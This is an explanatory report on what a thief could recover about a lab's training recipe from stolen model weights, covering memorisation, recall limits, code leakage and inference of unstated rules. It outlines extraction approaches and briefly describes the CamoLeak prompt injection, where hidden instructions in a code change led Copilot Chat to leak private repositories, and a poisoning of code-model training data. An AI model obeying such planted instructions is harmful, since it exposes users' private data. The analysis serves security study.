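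Barbero and colleagues could check their results only because the developers of these models had published the training data. Without that data, a thief would have many plausible examples but no way to tell which were real. This may not matter much to someone who wants to train a similar model, since the extracted examples worked fairly well as training data, but it would matter to someone trying to learn what the lab had done. The next section covers how well models can recall particular documents.

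### Why most of the recipe leaves no readable trace

The finished weights are the starting weights plus the sum of every adjustment made during training. The sum does not show the individual adjustments, so many different training histories can lead to nearly the same weights. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w that starts at 0, and its error is (w − 3)². After 50 training steps, w is 3.000 whether the learning rate is 0.1 or 0.3. A real network has many good solutions, and its training settings do affect which one it reaches. But a small change to the schedule or data may alter the weights no more than a different random start would, and a thief with only one model has no others to compare it with.

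Models with very different weights can also behave identically. In each feed-forward block of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the 11,008 internal units can be put in any order without changing the output, as long as the matrices are rearranged to match. The same recipe can therefore produce files that look nothing alike when compared number by number.

Some statistics survive such shuffling. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes each weight matrix W by the spread of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which does not change when someone reorders the units. It fits a curve to the largest eigenvalues and uses the curve's steepness, layer by layer, as a signature. In the paper's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which other developers made from it by further post-training, both have a value of about 2.85, while Llama 2's value is clearly different.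 *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also traces ancestry directly from released weight files. Because post-training hardly changes the signature, these methods can show which pretrained model a stolen one came from but reveal very little about how it was post-trained.

Some parts of a recipe are harder still to recover:

- **Learning-rate schedule.** At best, the weights give the sum of the rates, and only if the thief knows the weight decay. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, has no tensor of its own either.
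- **Data filtering.** An unused token suggests that some text was absent, but not whether the developer removed it or never collected it.
- **Reward design.** Sampling may recover some of the questions, as it did for Barbero and colleagues, but the scoring program runs outside the model.
- **Order of training stages.** The two explanations of the long rows in gpt-oss show how ambiguous the evidence is.
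- **Failed approaches.** A run that the lab abandoned changed a different set of weights, which may no longer exist.

### What outsiders learned from two leaks

In February 2023, Meta gave access to LLaMA to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Outsiders could now run and fine-tune the model without Meta's permission, and hobbyists soon had it working on laptops. But they learned little about how Meta had built it beyond what Meta's paper already described, including the architecture, the main training settings, and the data sources with their shares. Meta had also published code for running the model but not for training it, and the weights did not reveal the training code.

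The leak from the French company Mistral was a better test, because Mistral had published nothing about the model. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a compressed model with 70 billion parameters under the name "miqu". Its dimensions matched Llama 2, and its answers led people to suspect Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. Outsiders got a capable model and a good idea of its design, but not the data or training settings that Mistral had used to improve on Llama 2. Comparing signatures might now support the suspicion about the model's origin without the company's confirmation, although long retraining could blur the match.

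### What open-weight developers disclose

Developers who release weights on purpose vary widely in what they publish alongside them. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the company trained on trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, reused GPT-4o's filters for hazardous material, and used data that end in June 2024. The card also names the chips and the software framework. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) adds that the company used reinforcement learning and techniques informed by its most advanced internal models, but does not name those techniques.

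Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 come with both base and fine-tuned weights but without the fine-tuning data, the situation Morris and colleagues designed their method for. OLMo 2, by contrast, comes with its full training mixture, including the 939,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning. *TokenPrint* (2026), a method for tracing where models come from, notes that documentation may omit even the base model and that accounts of training data are often incomplete. If recipes were easy to recover from published weights, these omissions would protect very little. The gpt-oss models have been public since August 2025, and the analyses above found a little about their data and nothing usable about their training methods. Those analysts had small budgets, though, and a state intelligence service with a stolen model would have more people and computing power.

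### What the file gives away in the example lab

For the lab with six secrets, this is roughly what a thief would get from the weights, configuration file and tokenizer.

| Part of the recipe | What the thief gets |
|---|---|
| Attention variant | Most of it if the change needs new or reshaped tensors; possibly nothing if it exists only in code |
| Data-mixture proportions | An estimate for the text that trained the tokenizer, which may be old or borrowed; probably not the share of machine-written text |
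| Learning-rate scaling rule | Nothing usable from one model |
| Reward design | Nothing from the files; perhaps some of the task questions, by sampling |
| Private training library | Nothing beyond hints in the tensor names |
| List of failed approaches | Nothing |

The configuration file helps a thief most in identifying the attention variant. If the lab had restricted some layers to nearby text, as OpenAI did in gpt-oss, one line of the file would show it. Without the file, a thief would have to notice that the model performs badly and work out why. Even a thief who stole the lab's models in five sizes could not recover the learning-rate rule unless the lab had used the same weight decay for all of them and the thief could work out how many steps each had trained for.

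## How much of what a model is trained on can it later state?

A thief who finds little in the files can still run the stolen model and ask it about the lab's work. A model with verbatim recall of a passage can reproduce it word for word, usually when given the words that come before it, but may not be able to use its content to answer a question worded differently. For example, if one of the example lab's memos says "Run 41 diverged because the warm-up was too short", a model might complete that sentence from its first three words and still give a wrong answer to "What went wrong in run 41?" (Warm-up is the early part of training when the learning rate rises to its full value.) The ability to answer questions matters more here because the thief does not have the memos and cannot supply their opening words.

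### How much text the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much training data a model's weights can store. (Morris also led the work on approximating fine-tuning data.) On their definition, a model has memorised a passage to the extent that it helps to compress the passage into fewer bits. A model that gives a passage the probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits. But a good model also predicts some text that it has never seen, such as the answer to a sum, so they compare it with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge and count only the extra saving:

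memorised bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

"How much do language models memorize?" measured capacity by training models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The dataset was enlarged until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 35,600 sequences. Across all sizes, models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter when trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, usually summarised as 3.6.

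This figure is uncertain. It comes from models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters is 50,000 times larger than the largest of them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports similar experiments with another family of small transformers and finds only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, depending on how one fits the line. Morris and colleagues also mention an earlier estimate of about 2 bits.

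The disagreement hardly matters for a lab's internal documents. A model might have a trillion parameters, and the internal corpus a billion tokens. With a vocabulary of about 200,000, each token fits into 18 bits, so the whole corpus takes at most 2.25 gigabytes uncompressed.

| Bits per parameter | Capacity of a trillion-parameter model | Share that the corpus would need |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 450 GB | 0.5% |
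| 2 | 250 GB | 0.9% |
| 0.785 | 98 GB | 2.3% |

The weights already hold information from pretraining when fine-tuning starts, though. If the lab pretrained the model on 20 trillion tokens and each had an equal share of the 450 gigabytes, each would get 0.18 bits. An internal corpus of a billion tokens would then get about 22 megabytes, a hundredth of its raw size. In practice the shares are very unequal, because a developer can train on the internal corpus several times, and can do so at the end, when little other text competes with it for space. Capacity might become a constraint for a corpus as large as Google's. A trillion tokens would take 2.25 terabytes in raw form, five times the highest capacity in the table, although a model can predict much of that code without storing it.

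How much of a billion tokens a model can later state is limited by how often training presents each fact and in how many forms. Morris and colleagues show the effect of low exposure in a second set of experiments, on real web text with all duplicates removed. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a 64-token sequence and checked whether it produced the rest. With a very small dataset, the models completed every sequence. As the dataset grew, the success rate fell until it matched the rate for text outside the training set, so the remaining successes were good guesses.

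A passage can leave a trace in a model that cannot reproduce it. In some runs, a standard test based on how well the model predicts a passage distinguished training text from other text with a score of 0.97 out of 1, although the models reproduced none of the training text. A thief who already had a document could use such a test to check whether the lab had trained on it, but not to obtain documents they lacked.

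### What a model can recite

Real training data contain many duplicates, and models recall the data very unevenly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each token. In books published after the models were trained, the only extractable passages were copyright notices and popular quotations.

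Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. For 43% of the Harry Potter book, it would produce the next 50 tokens at least half the time, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection. In most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text had even a 0.1% chance of being reproduced this way.

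Repetition is the most likely explanation. People quote famous books all over the web, so a model's training data repeats the same passages many times. Cooper and colleagues included popular titles because they expected this, though they add that nobody fully understands why models memorise some texts and not others. Size also matters, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised much less than the larger version. But size can't be the only factor, because Meta's first LLaMA with 65 billion parameters is almost as large as the bigger Llama 3.1, yet it could reproduce 25% of Harry Potter, compared with 91% for the later model, counting passages with a probability of at least 1%.

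A few of a lab's internal files resemble Harry Potter in this respect, such as templates, standard configuration files and much-copied code (which the next section covers). Most memos and notes are more like *Sandman Slim*, and probably far less exposed. The test also gave the model the first half of every passage. Longer openings, of up to 800 tokens, brought out more text, with diminishing returns. Llama 3.1 reproduced nearly all of Harry Potter from the first few words of the first chapter, but anyone can look those words up, while a thief would have to guess how a lab's memos begin.

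### Why reciting a fact is not enough

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can recite its training text almost perfectly and still be almost unable to answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked them about the other half.

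| What the model trained on before fine-tuning | Questions it answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, in different orders | 96.6% |

In the first case, the model reproduced the biographies almost without error but answered few questions about them correctly. Making it more than five times as large and training it for 1,350 passes over the data did not help. The correct answers were mostly about birth dates, which always came straight after the name.

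Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the difference to where the model stores each fact. They trained simple classifiers to read the six attributes from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifiers could not read the employer until the word just before it. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding sentences instead of to the person's name, and a question containing only the name doesn't supply those sentences. With five varied biographies, the classifiers could read all six attributes as soon as the name had appeared.

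The order of training also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions into training from the start, a model with one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people whose questions it had never seen. They advise developers to add rewritten versions of rare but important documents, and some questions and answers, before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning often comes too late to fix the problem. Google did something similar with the second version of its engineering model, which it trained on internal documents before pretraining had finished.

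In another of their experiments, training on several varied biographies of some people made the model better at answering questions about people with only one biography. Training on a lab's well-documented projects could similarly help a model answer questions about a project described in a single memo, although the invented biographies all shared one simple structure and research notes do not.

### Facts that frontier models store but do not state

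The models in those experiments were small and trained on little except biographies. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in much larger models, testing 13 of them on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as stored if the model usually got it right when given the part of the article leading up to it, and as known only if the model usually answered all four differently worded questions about it correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33%.

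Rare facts made up much of the gap. The best models stored them almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Calderon and colleagues also found that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall a greater share of what they store. These results probably overstate how much a thief could recover from an internal research model, because even an obscure Wikipedia fact tends to appear on many websites in different words, while a remark in a meeting note may appear nowhere else.

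Letting a model reason before it answers recovered 40–65% of the facts that it had stored but could not recall directly. To study why reasoning would help with simple questions that need no working out, *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, sampling up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one answer was right, nearly doubling it for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on one set of questions.

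Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on that set still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with the phrase "Let me think" repeated over and over. The rest came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. When it invented one of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

A thief with the weights could let the model reason at length and sample many answers at little cost, and could also train it further. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to recall more of what their weights store. That work used public trivia questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain would extend to facts that appeared in only a few private documents.

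### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model which learns that A is B often cannot say what B is. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts always put the description before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". For these, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts that put the name first, it scored 50% in the trained direction and 0% in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one. The same models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt.

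This could hinder a thief more than its effect in ordinary use suggests, because internal documents tend to start from names that outsiders don't know. Suppose the example lab calls its attention variant Kestrel, and its documents say things like "Kestrel keeps training stable on long inputs". An employee can ask what Kestrel does, but a thief who has never seen the name has to ask how the lab keeps training stable on long inputs. To answer the thief, the model has to get from the description to the name, the reverse of the order in the documents.

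Later work suggests that part of the problem is retrieving facts the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models struggle to answer reversed questions but, in a multiple-choice test, recognise the right answer as often as they do for direct questions. The facts tested came from public sources, which may state the same fact in both directions, so the result may not hold for a lab's documents. If it does, a thief with a list of plausible techniques might get the model to pick the one the lab used, even if the model could not name it unaided.

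The cause of the reversal curse is still uncertain. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that models represent the same concept inconsistently when it appears in different roles, and proposes designs that avoid the problem but depend heavily on human help. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed only the training data. Their one-billion-parameter model answered 50% of reversed questions, compared with almost none after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could therefore reduce the problem, but would have to do so deliberately.

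### What fine-tuning adds, and how much of it comes back out

Much of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning is a slow way to add more. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short factual questions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first sorted the questions by whether the original model ever answered them correctly. The model's performance on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data. By then it had learned most of the answers the original model could already give, but only a small fraction of the new ones.

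After 50 passes the model had learned all the new facts, but its accuracy on test questions had fallen. A version trained only on new facts answered 37.5% of test questions correctly at its peak and 25.8% at the end. The accuracy of a version trained on a natural mixture of old and new facts fell only from 43.5% to 41.8%. The drop in accuracy was roughly proportional to the number of new facts the model had learned.

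A lab's private results are new to the model. A developer that stops training when general performance peaks may leave most of them unlearned, and one that continues may get a model that hallucinates more. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible reason, citing other researchers' finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The appearance of an internal term in the stolen model's answer is therefore weak evidence that the term belongs there.

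The 2024 experiment gave the model each fact as one question and answer, which is a poor way to teach it. Developers can instead fine-tune on synthetic documents, in which a language model writes many different texts that state a fact or take it for granted, and the developer trains on them as ordinary text. Berglund and colleagues did this on a small scale with invented celebrities, and their results suggest that training on enough paraphrases can enable a model to answer questions about a new fact in the direction in which the texts state it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even a crude form of rewriting, adding French translations of the biographies, raised accuracy to about 40%. They note that the model doing the rewriting does not need to know the subject.

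A developer has a good reason to train its research assistant to answer questions about internal documents, since an assistant that can only recite memos is not much use. But the better the model answers employees' questions, the more of the research recipe a thief should expect to get from it. The developer could train the model to refuse such questions, but this hides the knowledge without necessarily removing it.

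Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of its fine-tuning set a model reproduces when the questioner knows only the set's general subject. They fine-tuned open models for three passes on 5,040 examples of mathematics or coding problems, then had the models generate about 40,000 new problems on about 400 topics. With ordinary fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 2.38% of the mathematics questions (about 120) almost word for word, and Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 1.90% of the questions in a mixed set of mathematics and code.

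A thief would have some advantages over Furukawa and Oprea, who used only the models' text output. Someone with the weights can also see the probability of every token. A thief could also use paraphrases, which their count leaves out and which made up most of the matches that Barbero and colleagues found. But their main experiments trained the models to predict the questions as well as the answers, whereas Google masked the instructions and reviewers' comments, which should make those harder to recover. A model trained on a billion tokens of internal text would also have far more material to learn in each pass through its data than one trained on 5,040 problems.

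### A setting in thousands of files and an idea in one note

Apparently no one has published a study that trained a model on a real or simulated lab's experiments and then questioned it about the lab's recipe. Such a test would not be hard to run. A team could invent a recipe, generate the documents a lab would write while developing it, with realistic amounts of repetition, train a model on them, and compare its answers with those of a model that was not trained on them. Until someone does this, estimates have to rest on experiments with celebrities, biographies and books.

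Those experiments suggest that a model could state some of the example lab's secrets much more reliably than others. If 3,000 configuration files contain the same warm-up setting and the developer trains on them for three passes, the setting appears 9,000 times in training. The model would very likely write the right value when asked to draft a configuration file in the lab's format. It might not give that value when asked directly, because configuration files all have much the same layout, like the biographies with a fixed order. Documentation, code comments and reviewers' remarks about the setting would supply the variety that the files lack. The learning-rate scaling rule would be harder for the model to state if the files contain only the rule's results.

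An idea raised once in a meeting would appear three times in the same training run, always in the same words. The model would probably not reproduce the note, and would be even less likely to answer a question about it. But most ideas that turned out to matter would be restated in different words as engineers wrote proposals, ran experiments, reviewed code and explained results to colleagues. Reward design would probably be well covered, because a lab that trains its models on thousands of coding tasks will keep arguing about which shortcuts should lose credit.

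The list of failed approaches is an intermediate case. People record the experiments on a failed idea, perhaps discuss it briefly, and then stop writing about it. Each of the 200 ideas may therefore appear only a handful of times in the training data, and the reasons for dropping it only once or twice. A thief might get some of the names and a few of the reasons from the model.

Repetition also makes the model more likely to state the lab's longest-standing practices. If the lab used one data mixture for two years and changed it last month, most of its files contain the old proportions, and the model is more likely to give those than the ones used for the lab's newest system. Dates in the files would help only if the model had linked each mixture to its date. The biography experiments suggest that this depends on how consistently, and in how many different ways, the documents mention the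 two together.

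## Would the model reproduce the developer's private code?

A model is more likely to retain a lab's code than its memos, because engineers repeat code far more than they repeat prose. They often start a new experiment by copying the script from the last one. A repository also keeps earlier versions of each file, so a lab that trains on several dated snapshots shows the model the unchanged lines every time. Colleagues may describe the same method differently in their notes, but every use of a function must repeat its name exactly or the program will not run. A training library also contains the recipe in working form, while a memo describes only part of it.

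A model can reproduce private code in three ways. It may write out passages or whole files word for word, use the lab's function names, default values and conventions in new code, or write code that does the same job as a private function without resembling its text. A thief would value these differently, and researchers have measured them in separate experiments.

### Word-for-word copies

Code models memorise some of their training data. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) compared ten models and found that code models memorise less than models of ordinary language do, and that larger models memorise more. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) collected many outputs from CodeParrot, an open code model, without targeting any particular file. A thief could do the same without having any of the lab's files.

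Those models had learned from public code in pretraining. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, came closer to the case of an internal research model. They fine-tuned StarCoder2, a family of open code models, for three passes over 20,000 Java files that they had screened against its pretraining data. They gave a fine-tuned model 100 tokens from one of these files and checked whether it produced exactly the next 50. The table shows the results for the largest version, which has 15 billion parameters.

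| Copies of the passage in the fine-tuning data | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% |

A second copy of a passage made the fine-tuned model almost five times as likely to reproduce it. But the original model could already complete 30% of the most repeated passages, probably because they were boilerplate that appears in similar form elsewhere. A thief would therefore learn nothing from some of the genuine passages they recovered.

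A frontier-sized model would probably retain more of a lab's code than the models Salerno and colleagues tested. They conclude that smaller models are more prone to leaking fine-tuning data, but their figures support this only for passages with more than three copies, where the 3-billion-parameter version gained 36.8 points from fine-tuning and the 15-billion one gained 30.9. For less repeated passages, the larger model gained more. With two copies, for example, it gained 27.7 points and the smaller one gained 17.2.

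The reproduction rate also depended on the kind of code. Among passages with three copies, the largest model reproduced 69% of licence notices, 55% of data carriers (dictionaries and similar structures that hold values), 47% of documentation and 39% of program logic. Licence notices are public and worthless to a thief. Data carriers are more concerning because a training library often keeps its settings in them. The model also reproduced names, email addresses and links. If engineers had left a password in the code, the model might reproduce it too, which could help a thief break in elsewhere, but a password is not part of the recipe.

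Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, fine-tuned six models on 25 recent Python projects and also found that the models reproduced licences most often. Among types of actual code, import statements (the lines that load other modules) were the most common, followed by control flow (the conditions and loops that control which steps a program runs). The models reproduced control flow mostly as near-copies. Catal and colleagues then tested differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. The lightest of three noise settings almost eliminated recall of import statements and cut recall of licences by about 70%, but cut recall of control flow by only about 20%. The models still wrote code about as well as before, so a lab could easily adopt this defence, but it would give the least protection to control flow,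 the code the lab most wants to keep private.

Reproducing whole files is much harder than reproducing passages of 50 tokens. When Salerno and colleagues supplied 250 tokens instead of 100, the largest model completed 88.8% of the most repeated passages. A file that continues for another 2,000 tokens, perhaps 200 lines, contains 40 such passages. If the model's success on each were independent, its probability of reproducing the whole file would be 0.888⁴⁰, or about 0.9%. In practice the easy passages cluster, so a model would probably reproduce a few boilerplate files in full and make mistakes early in most others.

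The thief also needs a way to prompt the model for the code. Kini and colleagues put each file's path in Google's repository before its contents in the training text, and some examples contained several files in a row. A model trained this way learns to write a file's contents after its path, and to write a new path when a file ends. The thief could try likely paths or have the model generate them.

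Later training makes earlier code harder to extract. The largest StarCoder2 model reproduced 54.9% of a set of passages from its pretraining data before it was fine-tuned on Java, and 23.5% afterward. Google's engineering model went through post-training after training on the internal code, so some of that code may also have become harder to extract.

### Names, defaults and conventions

Finkler, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes*, fine-tuned small models on two private repositories. One was a database system with 13 million lines of C and C++, and the other was a facilities-management platform with 1.3 million lines of Java. The models learned to complete code at the cursor without any instruction. The team worked with the repositories' developers to choose test examples from files it had left out of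 training.

In one test, models had to complete a call to the database system's logging function, which takes a long list of arguments in a fixed order, many of them internal names. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b received the whole file up to that point and an instruction to complete the call. It got three required arguments and one optional one right but left out the structure around them. A much smaller fine-tuned model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote usable values for all the required arguments and three of the four optional ones, in the house style, but it chose a different severity level from the engineer's. Finkler and colleagues call values like this discretionary and say that models cannot predict them reliably.

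The measurements follow the same pattern. Finkler and colleagues counted the single-character edits needed to correct a prediction, ignoring surplus text at its end. For one fine-tuned model on the database code, the average fell from 84 to 42 edits for function calls and from 347 to 129 for logging. It rose from 188 to 229 for the bodies of "if" statements, which vary more.

A thief could probably learn the example lab's conventions without asking about the recipe, by asking the model for a script that starts a large training run. If the lab always clips its gradients (limits how far one training step can move the weights) at the same threshold, the model would probably write that threshold into any training script it produced. If the batch size is discretionary, and engineers choose it afresh for each run, the model would write a plausible number, but the thief would learn little from it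 about the lab's best practice.

Such a script would also give a thief names, which would help get around the reversal curse. If the model writes a script that loads a module called "kestrel", the lab's name for its attention variant, the thief can ask the model what Kestrel does.

### Working code that is not a copy

A model could also learn what a function does and rewrite it in different code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna et al., 2026) tested four open models for this, using functions in five programming languages. The researchers chose functions of 10 to 50 lines that a language model had judged to contain meaningful logic, such as business rules. They gave each model up to 250 tokens of the code before a function, followed by the function's first line, with its name and inputs, and let the model write the rest.

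A coding agent then wrote ten test inputs for each function, ran the original and the model's version, and compared their behaviour, including results, errors and changes to files. Meeus and colleagues counted the versions as equivalent if they matched on at least 80% of the inputs. Because a competent programmer can write some functions from the name alone, they also ran a checkpoint from before the model trained on that code. A function counted as memorised only if the earlier checkpoint failed.

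Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions passed this test despite being worded very differently from the original. The largest model, OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, had a rate of 1.0% to 3.4% depending on the language, and the 7-billion-parameter version had a lower one. Near-verbatim copies made up 0.3% to 1.0%. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities, and the trained model reproduced its logic in a completely restructured program. The earlier checkpoint wrote something unrelated.

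Memorisation of a function's text and memorisation of its behaviour overlap very little. A text comparison would have missed 92% of the functions that behaved like the original, and 67% of the functions whose text resembled the original behaved differently. A lab that checks its model by searching the outputs for copied lines would therefore miss most of the leaked logic, and a thief who obtained a near-copy would often have faulty code.

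Repeated meaning matters here too, even when the wording differs. In Python, the functions that the model rewrote had on average 83 relatives in the training data that did similar things in different words, compared with 14 for functions it had neither copied nor rewritten. The rewritten functions had less than one near-copy each. A lab whose engineers write a new version of the same stability check for every project would create many such relatives, and removing duplicate text before training would not remove them.

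These percentages are small, but a training library has many functions. A library of 40,000 lines, with an average of 20 lines per function, would have 2,000 functions, and rates of 1.0% to 3.4% would give a thief working equivalents of 20 to 68 of them. The true number could be higher, because Meeus and colleagues took only one answer per function and a thief can take hundreds. It could also be lower, because the OLMo 3 models had trained on much else since the earlier checkpoint, so part of the measured effect may reflect a general improvement at programming, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge.

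A working equivalent of the code might be worth more to a rival than a copy, since it contains the method without the lab's formatting and habits. Equivalents are hard to recognise, though, and Meeus and colleagues could do so only because they had the originals.

### Leaks from code assistants

Such leaks have received the most attention in code assistants, and RAND's framework for protecting insights lists "Autocomplete and Code Assistant Leakage" among its 44 attack vectors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an assistant may reveal sensitive code by accident or because an attacker has planted material in its training data. The vector covers both assistants that search a codebase and those trained on it. *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (2025) compares these two designs for code completion in industry.

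Neither of RAND's two examples involves an assistant writing out private code from its weights. The better-known one is CamoLeak, a vulnerability in GitHub's Copilot Chat. According to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, a researcher at the company found in June 2025 that instructions hidden in a proposed code change could make the assistant send out the contents of another user's private repositories. Copilot reads repositories when a user asks it something, using that user's permissions, so the stolen code came from the repositories, not the model's weights. GitHub reported a fix by 14 August.

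RAND's other example is a 2021 study in which attackers planted files in the public code used to train autocompletion models, so that the models would suggest insecure code. The files changed the models' weights, but the attackers extracted no information from the models.

### The private training library

The stolen model would reproduce some parts of the example lab's training library better than others. The table gives rough guesses based on the experiments above.

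| Part of the library | Presence in the training data | What the stolen model would probably write |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that each run's configuration file states, such as the clipping threshold | Thousands of files | The lab's usual value |
| The order of calls that starts a run | Every launch script | A nearly correct sequence, with the lab's names |
| A default value that callers leave out | The function's definition, in each version of the file | The right name, perhaps with the wrong value |
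| The check that pauses a run when its error jumps | Several projects, in different words | Possibly a working equivalent |
| Code that splits a layer across chips | One long file | Fragments |
| A workaround for a fault in one type of chip | A few lines | Nothing, or something invented |

The third row is easy to overlook. Programmers give an argument a default value so that nobody has to type it in each call. A value that everyone in the lab trusts may therefore appear in the code much less often than one that people keep changing. Run logs that print every setting would cancel this effect, so a lab that also trains its model on such logs would expose its defaults far more.

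Even an accurate fragment may not run. Meeus and colleagues found that most functions in real projects depend on imported packages, outside services or the object they belong to. Their agents had to build an environment for each function, with stand-ins for whatever was missing, which took about two minutes in Python and five in Rust. The agents reached a conclusive result for about 90% of the functions, while an automated method without an agent covered only 12.8%. A stand-in works in a test because it only has to return a prepared answer, but a training run needs the real component, which in a lab may be communication code written for its own network. Google's repository, for example, relies heavily on the company's own storage and processing systems instead of open-source equivalents, according to Kini and colleagues.

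The stolen model would also be good at using a library that the thief doesn't have. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on unfamiliar libraries, using two recently released public ones as stand-ins for private code. Llama 3.1 70B solved 44% of the tasks for one library at the first attempt when given a full description of every function required, and 36% without the descriptions. Models left out necessary conversions or called functions with missing arguments. Fine-tuning on exercises that a program had generated and checked raised scores by 14 to 32 points. A lab therefore has a good reason to train its research model on examples of using its library as well as on the library's source code. A thief could collect from such a model thousands of correct calls to functions that exist only on the lab's servers. These calls would show which functions the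 library has, what each one takes as input and in what order a run uses them. Engineers could write a replacement from that, though they would have to work out what happens inside each function.

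## Can a model state a rule that none of its training documents spelled out?

Even if no memo states the example lab's learning-rate rule, a person with the lab's configuration files could find it in an afternoon by plotting learning rate against model size. A thief has only the model's weights, so it matters whether training on those files left the model able to state the rule.

A model that stated such a rule without documents in its prompt to reason over would have to infer it from what it learned in training. The primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) illustrates out-of-context reasoning with the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined her birth year and that year's winner internally. If it first writes that she was born in 1989, it is reasoning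 in context. Out-of-context reasoning can also be inductive, drawing on many training examples that each give a little evidence for something none of them states. Evans suggests that part of this inductive reasoning happens during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent the data.

### Five hidden facts

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) report the main experiments on the inductive kind in *Connecting the Dots*. They wanted to know whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by censoring its training data, which is close to the lab's problem with its memos. Each test starts from a hidden fact, z. One procedure generates training documents that depend on z without stating it, and another generates questions of a different form, which a model can answer reliably only if it has learned z. The model has to answer without any of the training documents in its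 prompt and without writing out any steps.

They ran five versions of this test, mostly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | Hidden fact | What one training example showed | Training examples | Result when asked for the hidden fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The real city behind a code such as "City 50337" | The distance or direction between the coded city and a known one | 5,045 per city | Named the right city 56% of the time |
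| Coins | A coin's chance of landing heads | The result of one flip | 1,500 per coin, in each of four passes | Preferred 0.8 to 0.7, whichever was true |
| Functions | An arithmetic rule, such as x + 14 | One input and its output | About 2,500 per function | Wrote a correct definition 43% of the time |
| Mixture of functions | Which two of five functions produced the data | Three inputs and outputs, with no function named | 6,000 | Poor, though above the baseline |
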